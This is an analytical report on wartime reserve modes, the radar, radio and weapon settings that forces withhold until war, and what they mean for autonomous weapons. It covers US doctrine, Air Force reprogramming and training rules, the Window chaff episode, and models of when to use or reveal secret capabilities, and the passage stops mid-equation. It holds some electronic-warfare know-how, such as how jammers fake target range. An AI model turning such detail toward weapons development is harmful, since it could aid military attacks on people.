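# Wartime Reserve Modes and Autonomous Weapons: Running Settings Never Used in Peacetime

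## Reserve modes, crisis configurations and autonomous weapons

A wartime reserve mode (WARM) is a setting or procedure of a sensor, radio, weapon or countermeasure that an armed force keeps unused until war or emergency, because it works best when the enemy does not know about it. For example, a radar might have frequencies on which its crew never transmits in peacetime, or a missile might have a method of rejecting decoys that its owners have never used where others could observe it. Wartime reserve modes are part of electronic warfare, the use of electromagnetic energy to control the radio spectrum or to attack an enemy.

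An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If such a weapon switches to reserve settings when war begins, it uses code or data with little or no operating history. The enemy's equipment is probably changing at about the same time, and no person approves each engagement.

### How a radar, a warning receiver and a jammer affect one another

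A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, and the pulse must go out and back, so each microsecond of delay means about 150 metres of range. Engineers describe a radar's signal by its carrier frequency, its pulse length, the interval between pulses and the pattern in which the beam sweeps the sky. Together, these often identify the type of radar.

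A warning receiver on an aircraft picks up radar pulses, measures them and compares the measurements with a threat library, a list of known emitters and their signal characteristics. The library is part of the mission data, a loadable file that also sets how the electronic warfare system should respond to each emitter. An aircraft can often detect a radar before the radar can detect the aircraft, because the power of the pulse reaching the aircraft falls with the square of the distance, whereas the power of the echo returning to the radar falls with the fourth power. But if the library has no matching entry for a detected signal, the receiver may report an unknown emitter or the wrong one.

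The third piece of equipment is the jammer. It can drown the echo in noise, which works only if the noise covers the frequency the radar is using. It can also send back false echoes. A copy of the pulse returned two microseconds late makes the aircraft appear 300 metres farther away than it is. Making it appear closer is harder, because the false echo must arrive before the real one, so the jammer has to transmit before it receives the pulse. It can do this if its programmers already know the pattern of intervals between pulses. If the radar switches to a pattern they have never recorded, the false echoes appear in the wrong places. Jammers that store and replay each incoming pulse need less advance knowledge, but they cannot replay a pulse that has not arrived.

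Armed forces therefore spend peacetime collecting each other's signals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012), a US joint doctrine manual that has since been replaced, defines electronic reconnaissance as detecting, locating, identifying and evaluating foreign emissions. In electronic probing, one side deliberately sends signals into a potential enemy's equipment to learn what it does. A force that has recorded a radar for years can write the library entry, devise a jamming technique and test it without time pressure. If the same radar first transmits in an unfamiliar mode on the opening night of a war, the force has to do all of that work while the radar is guiding missiles.

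### The definition in US doctrine

The fullest public definition of reserve modes comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2012. It describes them as technical features and operating procedures of weapons, countermeasures, sensors, radios, navigation aids and threat-recognition equipment that will help "if unknown to, or misunderstood by, opposing commanders before they are used", but that an enemy could exploit or neutralise if it knew about them in advance. The definition's second sentence adds that forces deliberately hold these modes back, and that they are "seldom, if ever, applied or intercepted prior to such use". The Joint Chiefs' replacement manual, *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), repeats the first sentence almost word for word in its glossary but omits the second.

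The word "misunderstood" includes modes that an enemy has recorded but misread, so a reserve mode need not be wholly unseen. The wording also says "applied or intercepted", although secrecy requires only that nobody intercepts the mode. The surest way to prevent interception is never to apply the mode, but a force that does this has no more field experience with it than the enemy has.

Forces are also unlikely to change settings one at a time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect that as a crisis escalates towards armed conflict, operations in the electromagnetic spectrum will shift from coordinating who may transmit where to seeking superiority over the enemy, with coordinated action to exploit, attack, protect and manage the electromagnetic environment. In this report, "crisis configuration" means the whole set of modes, data files, permissions and connections that a force adopts when war begins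 or looks likely. Engineers may have tested each item separately without ever running them all together.

### Four things a force can withhold

The doctrinal definition covers at least four kinds of item, which differ in how an enemy could learn of them and how their owner could test them.

Waveforms and frequencies are the clearest example of reserve settings that use can expose, because anyone with a suitable receiver in range can record them the first time a radar or radio transmits them.

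Threat libraries transmit nothing, so an enemy can infer their contents only from how equipment behaves, for instance when a jammer responds promptly to a signal the enemy had thought secret. Their weakness is that an entry for an enemy's reserve mode may describe a signal nobody has ever received. The US Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) made its intelligence staff responsible for ensuring that work on predicting reserve modes continued. On request, the National Air Intelligence Center was to predict the full capabilities of threat systems, including reserve modes. It was to report these predictions through the same database that supplied the people programming the equipment, so a library built this way can contain both measured facts and informed guesses.

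A force can also keep the logic of a weapon or countermeasure in reserve. Examples are the rule a missile seeker uses to ignore chaff (thin metal strips that return false echoes), the timing of a flare dispenser, and the order in which a jammer tries its techniques. Observers see the effects of this logic only when someone fires the weapon or provokes the countermeasure, and even then they have to infer the logic from what they see.

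The "operating procedures" in the definition are tactics, such as when crews turn a radar on, how long they transmit, and which aircraft jam while others approach. The crew of an aircraft can learn a secret tactic in a briefing, then adjust or drop it in flight. An autonomous weapon has no crew, so someone has to write the tactic into its software or mission data beforehand, where it is subject to the same kinds of error as everything else stored there.

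### Withheld code and withheld values

Any of the four may reach the machine as withheld code or withheld values. Withheld code is instructions that do not run in peacetime. It may be installed in advance as dormant code, or it may arrive only when the crisis does. Withheld values are numbers, such as frequencies, intervals, thresholds or library entries, that ordinary code processes the same way it processes the peacetime numbers.

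The US Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) reflects this division, listing changes to mission data separately from changes to the operational flight program, the software that runs the equipment. When a requested change affects that program or the hardware, the centre handling the request must notify a second centre that supports the software.

The difference determines how much evidence a peacetime record provides about a reserve mode. Suppose a radar has run for 50,000 hours without a software fault. If its reserve mode is a separate block of code, those hours are evidence about the computer, the power supply and the shared routines, but almost none about the block itself. They are much stronger evidence if the reserve mode is a new table of frequencies that the everyday code reads.

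Peacetime operation may be weaker evidence that a reserve mode will work than it seems, even when both modes run the same code. An imaginary radar might send a pulse every 1,000 microseconds in peacetime and every 100 microseconds in its reserve mode. Only that number changes, but the processor now has to handle ten times as many pulses each second, which may fill a buffer that has never been full before. The shorter interval also affects how the radar measures range. With 1,000 microseconds between pulses, any echo from within 150 kilometres returns before the next pulse leaves. With 100 microseconds, the limit is 15 kilometres. An echo from an aircraft 20 kilometres away then arrives 33 microseconds after the following pulse, and a naive calculation places the aircraft at 5 kilometres. Radar designers know this problem well and write routines to resolve it, but in this radar the routine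 may seldom have run at the peacetime setting.

The label "only data" is therefore of little use without knowing which instructions will run for the first time, and which previously used instructions will run on numbers outside the range they have handled before. The label is even less informative for machine-learned components. A neural network that classifies signals runs the same few generic operations whatever it has learned, and the learned values determine nearly all of its behaviour, so replacing them replaces the classifier even if the code stays the same.

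### Autonomy, coupling and complexity

An autonomous weapon system is one that selects and engages targets itself. A missile that flies itself to a target chosen by a pilot does not meet this definition, but a loitering munition does if it circles over an area, searches for radar emissions, matches them against a threat library and dives on a match. An error in that library can cause an error in what the weapon attacks.

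Tight coupling means that one part's action affects others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. A radar that changes frequency, a jammer that follows it and a munition that homes on one or the other can go through several rounds of action and response before a person has read the first alert. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to stop one component's mistake from leading to another.

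Interactive complexity is the tendency of a system's parts to affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. It differs from coupling, which concerns speed, and a system can have either without the other. Both terms come from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents.

Reserve modes could cause a weapon to mistake a friendly radar for a hostile one. The Department of the Air Force considers data on both American and adversary emitters essential for equipment to identify signals correctly. If a friendly radar switched to a reserve mode too secret to share with the people who wrote a friendly loitering munition's signal library, the munition's software would find no friendly entry for the signal and might assign it to the nearest hostile one. This case is hypothetical, but interference between friendly systems is a recognised problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff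 conceded in 2012 that preventing friendly electronic warfare from degrading friendly equipment is not always possible. They left the commander to decide which system had priority, which works only if someone notices the conflict in time.

Human operators sometimes notice faults. In both manuals, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a trained operator may thwart jamming by changing frequency, and that a proficient one may be able to work around degraded equipment. Those passages are about enemy attack, not faults in one's own new settings, but the skill is similar. An operator who sees a track jump several kilometres between sweeps, or a contact that no other sensor confirms, can hold fire and ask. An autonomous weapon that receives the same false track acts on it, unless its designers foresaw that kind of error and programmed a check for it.

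Human operators are a limited safeguard when a reserve mode is first used. An operator who has never used the mode does not know how it looks when it works, and so may mistake a fault for normal behavior or the reverse. During a missile attack, there may also be no time for doubt. A firmer advantage of human operators is that they differ from one another. One crew may distrust a display that another believes, while a hundred munitions loaded with the same file will all misread the same signal in the same way. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share code, data or design.

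### What can be known beforehand

The owners of a configuration that has never been used in real operations can draw on its design, the results of any tests they could run out of the enemy's sight, and the record of peacetime modes that share some of its parts. They cannot know its operational profile, which is how often the system will meet each kind of input in actual use. Part of that input is the enemy's reaction to the mode, and there is no reaction to record until the mode is first transmitted.

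Outsiders have much less evidence. Unclassified documents define reserve modes and assign duties for them. They also show that the practice has had formal standing for decades, since the 1994 US Air Force instruction cites an implementation plan for reserve modes from October 1987 and a Joint Chiefs policy memorandum on them from July 1990. But the settings themselves are secret by design, and so is most of what would show whether they worked. Much of the argument about how such modes will behave therefore rests on analogy with accidents in civil and military software, reliability statistics, and laboratory experiments on signals that are new to a classifier. These analogies may make reserve modes look less reliable than they are, if armed forces test them far more thoroughly than anything public suggests, or more reliable, if secrecy keeps out people who would have found the faults.

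## What doctrine and regulations say about withheld modes

US joint doctrine covers reserve modes directly but briefly. Air Force regulations on reprogramming, exercises and peacetime transmissions are much more detailed, but most of the detail is about mission data in general. It applies to reserve modes by close analogy, because a reserve setting stored as data would probably reach an aircraft by the same route and under similar secrecy rules.

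### US policy since the 1980s

Besides their 1987 plan and 1990 memorandum on reserve modes, the Joint Chiefs issued a plan for coordinating reprogramming between the services in October 1986 and a memorandum on electronic warfare in January 1990. The evidence for all four is a list of policies that the US Air Force partly implemented through its 1994 reprogramming instruction. The list gives only titles and dates, but it suggests that the Joint Chiefs considered reserve modes important enough for a policy of their own, and that the Air Force saw them as connected with reprogramming.

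In 2012 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed wartime reserve modes among the principal activities of electronic warfare, along with jamming, reprogramming and stealth. In 2020 they classed the use of these modes as electromagnetic protection, which means keeping friendly equipment working despite jamming or interference. The same list of protection examples includes radios that change frequency, radars that vary the interval between pulses, and missile logic that rejects flares. Despite this classification, the definition of reserve modes still extends to weapons and countermeasures. It sets no rule about who may order a switch to a reserve mode or what testing must come first.

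### How a new signal leads to a new data file

PACER WARE is the unclassified code name for the Department of the Air Force's process for changing its electronic warfare equipment. The process has four stages: detecting a change in signals, judging its impact, reprogramming, and delivering the result. It would apply, for example, if an enemy radar transmitted in a reserve mode for the first time and the warning receiver on a US aircraft failed to identify it.

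Detection might begin with the crew's report after the mission or with recordings from intelligence sensors. A squadron in Texas runs software that flags emissions whose measurements fall outside known limits. Reprogramming centres, the units that write mission data, can then ask intelligence analysts whether the new measurements reflect a real mode of the radar.

Engineers at a centre use analysis and laboratory tests to work out how the aircraft's equipment will respond to the signal. They and the operational command then decide whether to do nothing, change tactics, change the mission data or flight program, alter the hardware or buy new hardware. The centre also sends the affected units a message that describes the problem and suggests interim measures. Units may first learn of the new signal from this message. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect commanders to consider changing tactics first,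 for example by avoiding the radar, because changing software or hardware takes longer.

The centre must test any new mission data in the laboratory. The Department of the Air Force accepts a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real equipment receives simulated signals, but also accepts a computer simulation or "critical analysis". A flight test follows only "if required", so a change can satisfy the rule without running on the equipment it is for.

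The rules also cover interference between equipment on the same aircraft. A blanking system prevents it by briefly silencing one transmitter or receiver while another works. If a software or hardware change alters what an aircraft transmits, engineers must evaluate the effect on blanking, test any new blanking settings, and field them together with the change. This is one of the few public rules that address how a new setting affects other equipment, but it applies only within a single aircraft, and a crisis configuration involves many aircraft.

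The centre delivers the finished file over a classified network. The major command, one of the Air Force's large organisational divisions, then authorises its use. This allows units to load the file but does not order them to. A commander, advised by an electronic warfare officer, makes the final decision on which software to load. Maintenance crews install the file, and the unit must report the installation within 72 hours of finishing it.

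The department does not count a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft, so it requires no modification proposal. This sensibly speeds up changes, and the laboratory test still applies. But new numbers can make old code behave in new ways, as the example of the radar with a shorter pulse interval showed, so the amount of paperwork is a poor guide to how far a change takes the equipment from its tested behaviour.

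### Deadlines and validation

Each change has one of three priorities:

| Priority | Usual circumstances | How centres work | Target | Tests with loading and support equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Combat | Around the clock, to the exclusion of other work | Release within 24 hours | After units receive the data |
| Urgent | Crisis | Normal duty hours, ahead of all but emergency work | Release and delivery within 72 hours | Before units receive the data |
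| Routine | Day-to-day operations | As part of scheduled updates | Varies | Before units receive the data |

The deadlines are flexible. The 24-hour goal depends on how complex the change is, and commands and centres can negotiate the timing of urgent changes. The deadlines are also counted only from when someone has "validated" the required change.

Validation can mean two things in this process. A major command validates a unit's request for a change, while intelligence analysts validate that the enemy's signal has changed. Reprogramming centres start work without waiting for the analysts. The Department of the Air Force requires them to consider the analysts' assessment, but not to let it delay the change.

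This is hard to reconcile with joint doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define reprogramming as a response to "validated changes" and call validation the most important step in the first phase. After analysts have ruled out an error by the sensor that recorded the signal, validation distinguishes a real new capability from a probable malfunction in the enemy's radar. If a centre moves on without validating a signal that came from a malfunction, the threat library gains an entry for a mode that does not exist, and the receiver may later match another signal to it.

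Still, the Air Force's choice is easy to defend. When a radar is guiding missiles at aircraft, a provisional entry that night may be more useful than a confirmed one a week later, and the centre can correct it afterwards. The choice is safest when people know that the entry is provisional. Centres send units a message describing the effects of each change, partly to help aircrews and commanders decide whether to adopt it. A pilot who has read the message can treat an odd identification with suspicion. A loitering munition has only the file, so it will treat provisional and confirmed entries alike unless its designers gave it a way to distinguish them.

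In an emergency, the department also lets units receive new mission data before the centre has tested whether it works with the equipment that loads it and checks the installed system. The data itself must still be tested in the laboratory, and the shortcut does not cover changes to the flight program. The main danger is confusion on the flight line, since test equipment may report a fault that the jammer does not have. A centre can tell maintenance crews to ignore a false alarm it knows about, but after an emergency release the crews may see the alarm before the centre learns of it.

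### What the exercises rehearse

The US Air Force practises this process in exercises called SERENE BYTE. In 1994 it required at least one worldwide exercise a year and quarterly exercises in transmitting data. Participants in the annual exercise recorded how long each critical step took.

By 2021 the Department of the Air Force had replaced this timetable with "periodic" exercises at three levels. Exercises directed by Air Force headquarters normally cover the whole process, from collecting intelligence to checking the changed equipment in combat units. Major commands test whether emergency data reaches their units, and look for weaknesses in communications and support equipment. Wings and groups, which operate the aircraft, use exercises to train their people in reprogramming. Unit commanders may decline to take part in a major command's exercise if they report a reason, such as a deployment.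 A large real reprogramming action can also replace the regular exercise.

These exercises mainly rehearse producing, delivering and loading data. An exercise can count as complete once a unit has loaded the number of systems the organisers requested, whereas a real action requires reports on the whole fleet. Operating with the new data is a smaller part of the stated aims, though the headquarters exercises include "validating equipment changes in combat units", which could mean anything from a check on the ground to a flight against simulated radars. The department also wants SERENE BYTE built into large-force exercises, so some crews may well fly with data they have just received.

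Even then, the data might not be what they would use in war. A smooth SERENE BYTE exercise is good evidence that a file can get from a centre to an aircraft in time, but much weaker evidence about how the aircraft will behave when the file contains wartime settings and an enemy is reacting to them.

### Training data and operational data

Air Force Global Strike Command's *Electronic Attack Training and Emissions Control (EMCON) Procedures* (2018) is the clearest public account of how a force avoids transmitting with its wartime settings in peacetime. The command operates the B-1, B-2 and B-52 bombers. Its rules for peacetime jamming are meant to stop adversaries from collecting the settings and techniques its aircraft would use in war.

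The bombers therefore have two kinds of mission data file. The operational file contains the combat settings. The training file contains "generic" techniques or less capable versions of those settings, and crews use it on ranges, at the sites that score their jamming, and overseas. Crews may use the operational file on any combat mission, including in a small war that a larger adversary is watching, so it is not a reserve mode. A force could leave its most valuable modes out of even this file. But forces withhold the operational file and reserve modes for the same reason, and with the same effect on experience.

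A unit needs written permission from Air Force Global Strike Command to use operational data on a training flight. It must apply at least 45 days ahead and give the date, time, area, number of aircraft, the data it wants to use, and the training results it hopes for, which the command needs because it weighs the value of the training against the risk of exposure. If the command approves, planners must get advance notice of satellites and make sure no foreigners can see how well the jamming works against ground threats. At the Nellis range in Nevada, they must also shut down an unencrypted microwave link. The command bans operational data at Nellis during exercises with foreign participants.

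The rules are even stricter on deployment. A group commander may approve loading the operational file, but crews may not enable the system to transmit unless they are on an actual combat mission. Many crews may therefore transmit with the operational file for the first time in combat.

Testing is an exception. At Nellis, and at Eglin in Florida, aircraft may transmit current or newly developed operational settings under an approved test plan. The command considers these ranges controlled enough to prevent compromise. At least some wartime settings can therefore be transmitted in peacetime, where engineers can look for faults. Such tests can expose a setting that fails outright, but they are less likely to reveal a fault that appears only after hundreds of flights or only when many aircraft use the setting together.

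Training rules may also prevent a force from practising with a setting that it would not mind an adversary seeing. The Joint Chiefs have a separate manual on electronic attack during tests, training and exercises in the United States and Canada, and Air Force Global Strike Command requires its crews to know and follow it. Crews need clearance for the frequencies they jam, and normally may not transmit until they enter the cleared area around a site. If a simulated threat appears outside the authorised frequencies, they only pretend to jam it. They may drop chaff only in areas that have passed an environmental assessment.

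The command also tells its crews, in capital letters, to train as they intend to fight, and it recognises the conflict. It advises that simulated environments are the best way to reproduce heavily contested conditions, because airspace and spectrum are limited and modern threats are hard to imitate. Crews can presumably use wartime settings more freely in a simulator, but the simulated radars react only in ways their programmers have thought of.

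A good record on training flights is little evidence about values found only in the operational file, and annual checks do not make up for this. A B-52 that passes its annual test counts as fully mission capable in electronic warfare, although Air Force Global Strike Command warns that the test "does not adequately evaluate all aspects" of that capability. The command gives the same warning about the B-1 and the B-2, and uses a further assessment programme, COMBAT SHIELD, and scored training ranges to assess the capability more fully.

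The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that equipment in general is more likely to have safety, reliability and interoperability problems in an electromagnetic environment other than the one it was designed and tested for. A major war would create such an environment even if every force kept its peacetime settings. Reserve modes on both sides would make that environment even less like anything the equipment had operated in before.

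### A process designed for slower threats

*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the reprogramming process can keep up with changing threats. The Air Force's Air Combat Command commissioned the study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The study found that, until recently, threats changed slowly enough that centres could update mission data, and even spend months updating a flight program, without harming operations. Newer radars and jammers are more complex and adapt more readily. It concluded that US equipment now needs to detect a change and produce a response within seconds to minutes.

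The Air Force's fastest target, 24 hours, is far longer than the seconds to minutes that future fighting is expected to require. That estimate comes from expert interviews, field observation, process analysis and technology forecasts, not from measurements in combat. But even if it is ten or twenty times too demanding, the present process falls short.

The months it can take to change a flight program also matter for a force's own reserve modes. If a mode fails on the first night because of a wrong value in the mission data, a centre may be able to correct it in a day or so, but a fault in withheld code could take far longer to repair. The Department of the Air Force has a procedure for urgent and emergency changes to flight programs, but releasing code quickly does not shorten the time needed to write and test it. The force might have to give up the mode for the rest of a short war.

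Vedula and colleagues recommend faster mission data updates, including during flight, and software that engineers can change in smaller pieces. In the longer term they favour cognitive electronic warfare, in which machine-learning algorithms on the aircraft learn about new signals and reprogram its equipment in flight. That could meet the target of seconds to minutes. It would also remove most of the people now involved in responding to a new signal: the analyst who checks whether the signal is real, the engineer who tests the change and the commander who decides whether to load it. Every response the system invented would be new when first used, like a reserve mode, but nobody would have examined it beforehand, so any checks would already have to be on board.

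### Foreign modes and secret policies

The documents cited so far are all American and are a poor guide to how Russia, China, India or the other NATO members manage reserve modes. They do show that US planners expect other countries to have them. Besides ordering intelligence staff to predict foreign reserve modes, the US Air Force told its major commands in 1994 to keep their requests for intelligence on threat systems, including such modes, complete and current. According to the Department of the Air Force, the database behind today's threat libraries still holds both observed and assessed values.

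If analysts assess a foreign reserve mode's values correctly, the equipment may recognise the mode on the first night. If they are unsure and allow a wide range of values, the library is more likely to contain the real signal, but also more likely to match a harmless or friendly one.

Data on friendly systems also has gaps. The department keeps signal data on US equipment in a separate database and forwards only "portions" of it to the one that reprogramming centres use. Secrecy may or may not be the reason. Programme managers need to review the data on their systems only once every three years. The department also orders staff in its air operations centres to report friendly anomalies that cause false identifications or inappropriate responses, so it evidently expects some to occur. Such a report can only prevent a mistake from being repeated, and an autonomous weapon's first mistake could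 be an attack.

The joint policy on reprogramming is secret, and the Air Force distributes mission data and much of the guidance on it over a classified network. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from these sources how many reserve modes the US has, how many are code and how many are data, or how often engineers run them. They can tell from the rules for Nellis and Eglin that operational settings may be used on the air in an approved test, but not whether any reserve mode ever has been.

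## Models of when to keep a military capability secret

In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg confused German radar by dropping millions of strips of chaff, code-named Window. The strips were aluminium foil cut to about half the radar's wavelength. The Royal Air Force (RAF) could have used Window earlier but, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, held back for fear that the Luftwaffe would copy it and use it against British radar. Germany had shelved the same device for the same reason.

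The surprise worked on the first night, when the RAF lost 12 of 791 bombers. The History Learning Site estimates that it might have expected to lose about 50. The advantage shrank as German fighters changed their tactics. On 31 August, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, the RAF lost 7.6% of the bombers it sent to Berlin, although Berlin was also farther away and better defended. In October, the Luftwaffe dropped its own strips during a raid.

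Window was in effect a reserve mode, though it wasn't called one. British secrecy protected less than planners believed, because German engineers had worked on the same strips since 1941, according to *Düppel considerations*, an account of the German programme. But the delay in using Window did keep Germany holding back from using the strips, and it gave Britain time to field newer radars that officials expected to cope with them.

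### Waiting for high enough stakes

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) built a general model that treats double agents, broken codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard operating procedures as the same kind of resource. Using any of them risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important event. Reserve modes fit this description well, but the model is a theory of how to make that choice and isn't evidence of what armed forces actually do.

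The main variable is the stakes, meaning how much the resource could achieve on a given occasion. The owner knows the present stakes but only the probabilities of future ones. Stakes depend partly on relevance, so a resource for deceiving tank commanders has low stakes in an air battle, however important the battle is. Axelrod proved that the best policy in this model is to use the resource whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold and otherwise wait.

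Axelrod illustrates the rule with a dice game, and his figures fit a game played as follows. Each roll sets the stakes. A player who uses the resource wins twice the number shown, in dollars, and the game ends. A player who waits pays the number shown and rolls again. If the player waits for a three or higher, the winning roll averages 4.5 and pays $9. The player waits an average of 0.5 times per game, at an average of $1.50 each time, so waiting costs 75 cents and the policy is worth $8.25. Using the resource on the first roll is worth only $7. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays for so many lower rolls first.

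The example shows that a player can wait too long or not long enough. It has two simplifications that matter for war. It maximises average winnings, so it ignores players who could not survive a run of losses. It also assumes that the stakes do not depend on what the player does, whereas in a real crisis an enemy's behaviour may depend on which weapons it thinks it faces.

### Stealth and persistence

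*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) extended the model to cyber weapons, many of which exploit a software flaw that the target has not yet discovered. An attacker can sometimes use such a weapon more than once, but can also lose it without using it if the target fixes the flaw. The model therefore has two survival probabilities. Stealth (S) is the probability that a weapon will still be usable next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence (P) is the probability that it will still be usable next year if its owner does not use it now. Both depend on the target's vigilance as well as on the weapon.

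The other quantities are the threshold T, the average gain G from using the resource when the stakes reach that threshold, and a discount factor w, which is 0.9 if a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. If q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, then the value V of owning the resource is

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers the years in which the owner uses the resource, gains G and has a chance S of keeping it. The second part covers the years of waiting. Solving for V gives

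V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. An owner who waits for a three or higher uses the resource in two thirds of years and gains an average of 4.5 each time, which makes the resource worth 5.77. Using it at every opportunity is worth 5.47, and waiting for a six is worth 2.94. Three is the best of the six possible thresholds.

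Higher persistence makes it better to wait. If persistence is 1 and stealth is 0.5, the best threshold rises to four, whereas a resource with a persistence of only 0.1 is best used at once. Higher stealth has the opposite effect, because an owner who will probably still have the resource after using it has less reason to save it. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.7, the best policy is to use the resource every year. Axelrod and Iliev also found that the best threshold rises when a few rare events matter far more than all the others, as they do in international affairs.

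A typical reserve mode has all the features that favour waiting. Its stealth is low because an enemy can record a new radar waveform the first time it is transmitted. Its persistence is high because the waveform may stay secret for years if nobody uses it. The stakes are also far higher in a major war than in the skirmishes before it. On these assumptions, the case for withholding the mode is strong. This also means, as Axelrod and Iliev warn, that an adversary's behaviour when little is at stake is a poor guide to what it could do in a major conflict.

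These models are weakest in the numbers they rely on. For cyber weapons, Axelrod and Iliev could cite data showing that attacks through previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, and that over three years researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers. No comparable public figures exist for reserve modes, although recent wars provide some evidence of how quickly exposed modes lose value.

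The paper's historical cases are also better as illustrations than as tests, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after they knew what had happened. Stuxnet, a computer worm, disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, but it stayed hidden for 17 months. Low persistence and good stealth both favour early use, and its makers apparently used it early. In 2010, China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in a dispute over a detained trawler captain. China controlled 97% of world exports and could probably have kept that leverage for years, but after the cutoff Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes.

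### When revealing a secret pays

In these models, a resource has value only when its owner uses it. But an unused weapon can also be valuable if an enemy knows about it and acts more cautiously as a result. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare a completely secret weapon to the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which retaliates automatically against any nuclear attack but deters nobody because its owners have kept it secret. Announcing a secret capability without explaining it may not help, since the enemy can dismiss the announcement as a bluff. A demonstration is more convincing but helps the enemy develop a countermeasure.

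The two political scientists suggest that governments consider whether a capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. A government loses least by revealing a capability when it has a substitute and the adversary would be slow to respond. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) uses similar conditions to explain what states do. It argues that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary's ability to develop countermeasures is in doubt.

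Their Cold War examples include both concealment and disclosure. In the 1960s, the United States tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines very successfully, and kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of the capability. In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command and control, which it concealed because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. Other sources could provide similar intelligence, and changing the Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive.

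A government may also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long argue that the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by letting the Soviets learn that the technology was effective while feeding them false details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

This record fits the argument, but much of the evidence is weak. The account of CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence sources, and Green and Long infer the reasons for releasing the airliner intercepts. The Soviet Union had no counter to stealth in 1988, but that may be due more to the difficulty of the physics than to the deception.

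The two conditions mostly favour concealing reserve modes. Once an enemy has recorded a secret waveform, it may need only days to add it to a threat library. A force could risk revealing a good waveform only if it had others in reserve.

Revealing a capability can also help others to build it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long, debates this risk. Both the British and the Germans feared it with Window, but the survival probabilities in Axelrod and Iliev's model do not capture it. One of these, stealth, is the probability that the owner can use a resource again after using it once. Window's stealth was not zero, because it remained useful to the RAF after Hamburg, but the Luftwaffe could now use it too. The model would have to subtract that harm from the gain.

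*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence think tank, sets out more detailed criteria for deciding whether to reveal a capability. They are how much the competitor cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy would react, how quickly and at what cost it could respond, and how soon the revealing state could take the next step. Mahnken warns that a competitor unaware of real secret capabilities may become too confident of winning, and so more willing to fight. He also suggests revealing obsolete or failed projects so that competitors waste money countering them. If states do this, foreign reserve modes become harder to predict, because some of the modes analysts hear about may not exist.

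The military benefits of surprise can outweigh the political benefits of disclosure. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* presents a mathematical model of crisis bargaining in which a strong state wants its opponent to know its strength while they negotiate, but to underestimate it if they fight. The state may therefore pretend to be weak, even if it gets a worse deal as a result. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: when doing so could substitute for direct military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Demonstrating a reserve mode in a crisis might also be its first operational use. If the mode failed in public, it would no longer be secret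 and the state could no longer use it as a threat.

### When the mode might not work

The models generally assume that a secret capability will work. Axelrod and Iliev do allow for losses as well as gains, and say their model most needs better ways of estimating both. They point out that Stuxnet's code escaped from its target, probably to its makers' surprise, and did political damage that the makers may not have weighed properly. But they give no separate probability that a resource will fail, and their numerical examples leave failure out.

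Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's journal article in *Article Review 145*, objects that a weapon kept completely secret is likely to perform poorly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions, and "could prove altogether inert". Even chaff had little or no effect in early American tests, because the strips stuck together and fell in clumps. An engineer fixed this by designing a cartridge that gave the strips an electric charge so that they repelled one another.

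Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice a problem. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack clearance for the secret capabilities. These players have to trust that the capabilities exist and will work, and one American wargamer called them "magic pixie dust". Very few people can see all the secret programmes, and those few are usually senior and busy, so it is hard to find out whether one programme's reserve mode interferes with another's.

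The following extension of Axelrod and Iliev's model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let f be the probability that a mode fails the first time its owner uses it in operations. If it works, the owner gains the full stakes. If it fails, the owner loses h times the stakes, for example because a jammer blinds friendly radars. The average gain from a first use is then G multiplied by k, where

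k = 1 − f(1 + h)

If every use carried this same risk, the best threshold would not change as long as k was above zero. Every threshold would lose the same share of its value. The timing changes only because the first use can reveal a fault that engineers then repair. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that they always repair it within a year and that the mode never fails again. If the mode is still secret enough to be useful, its value from then on is V, as in the original model. The value U of a mode that nobody has yet used is

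U = q(kG + wSV) + (1 − q)wPU

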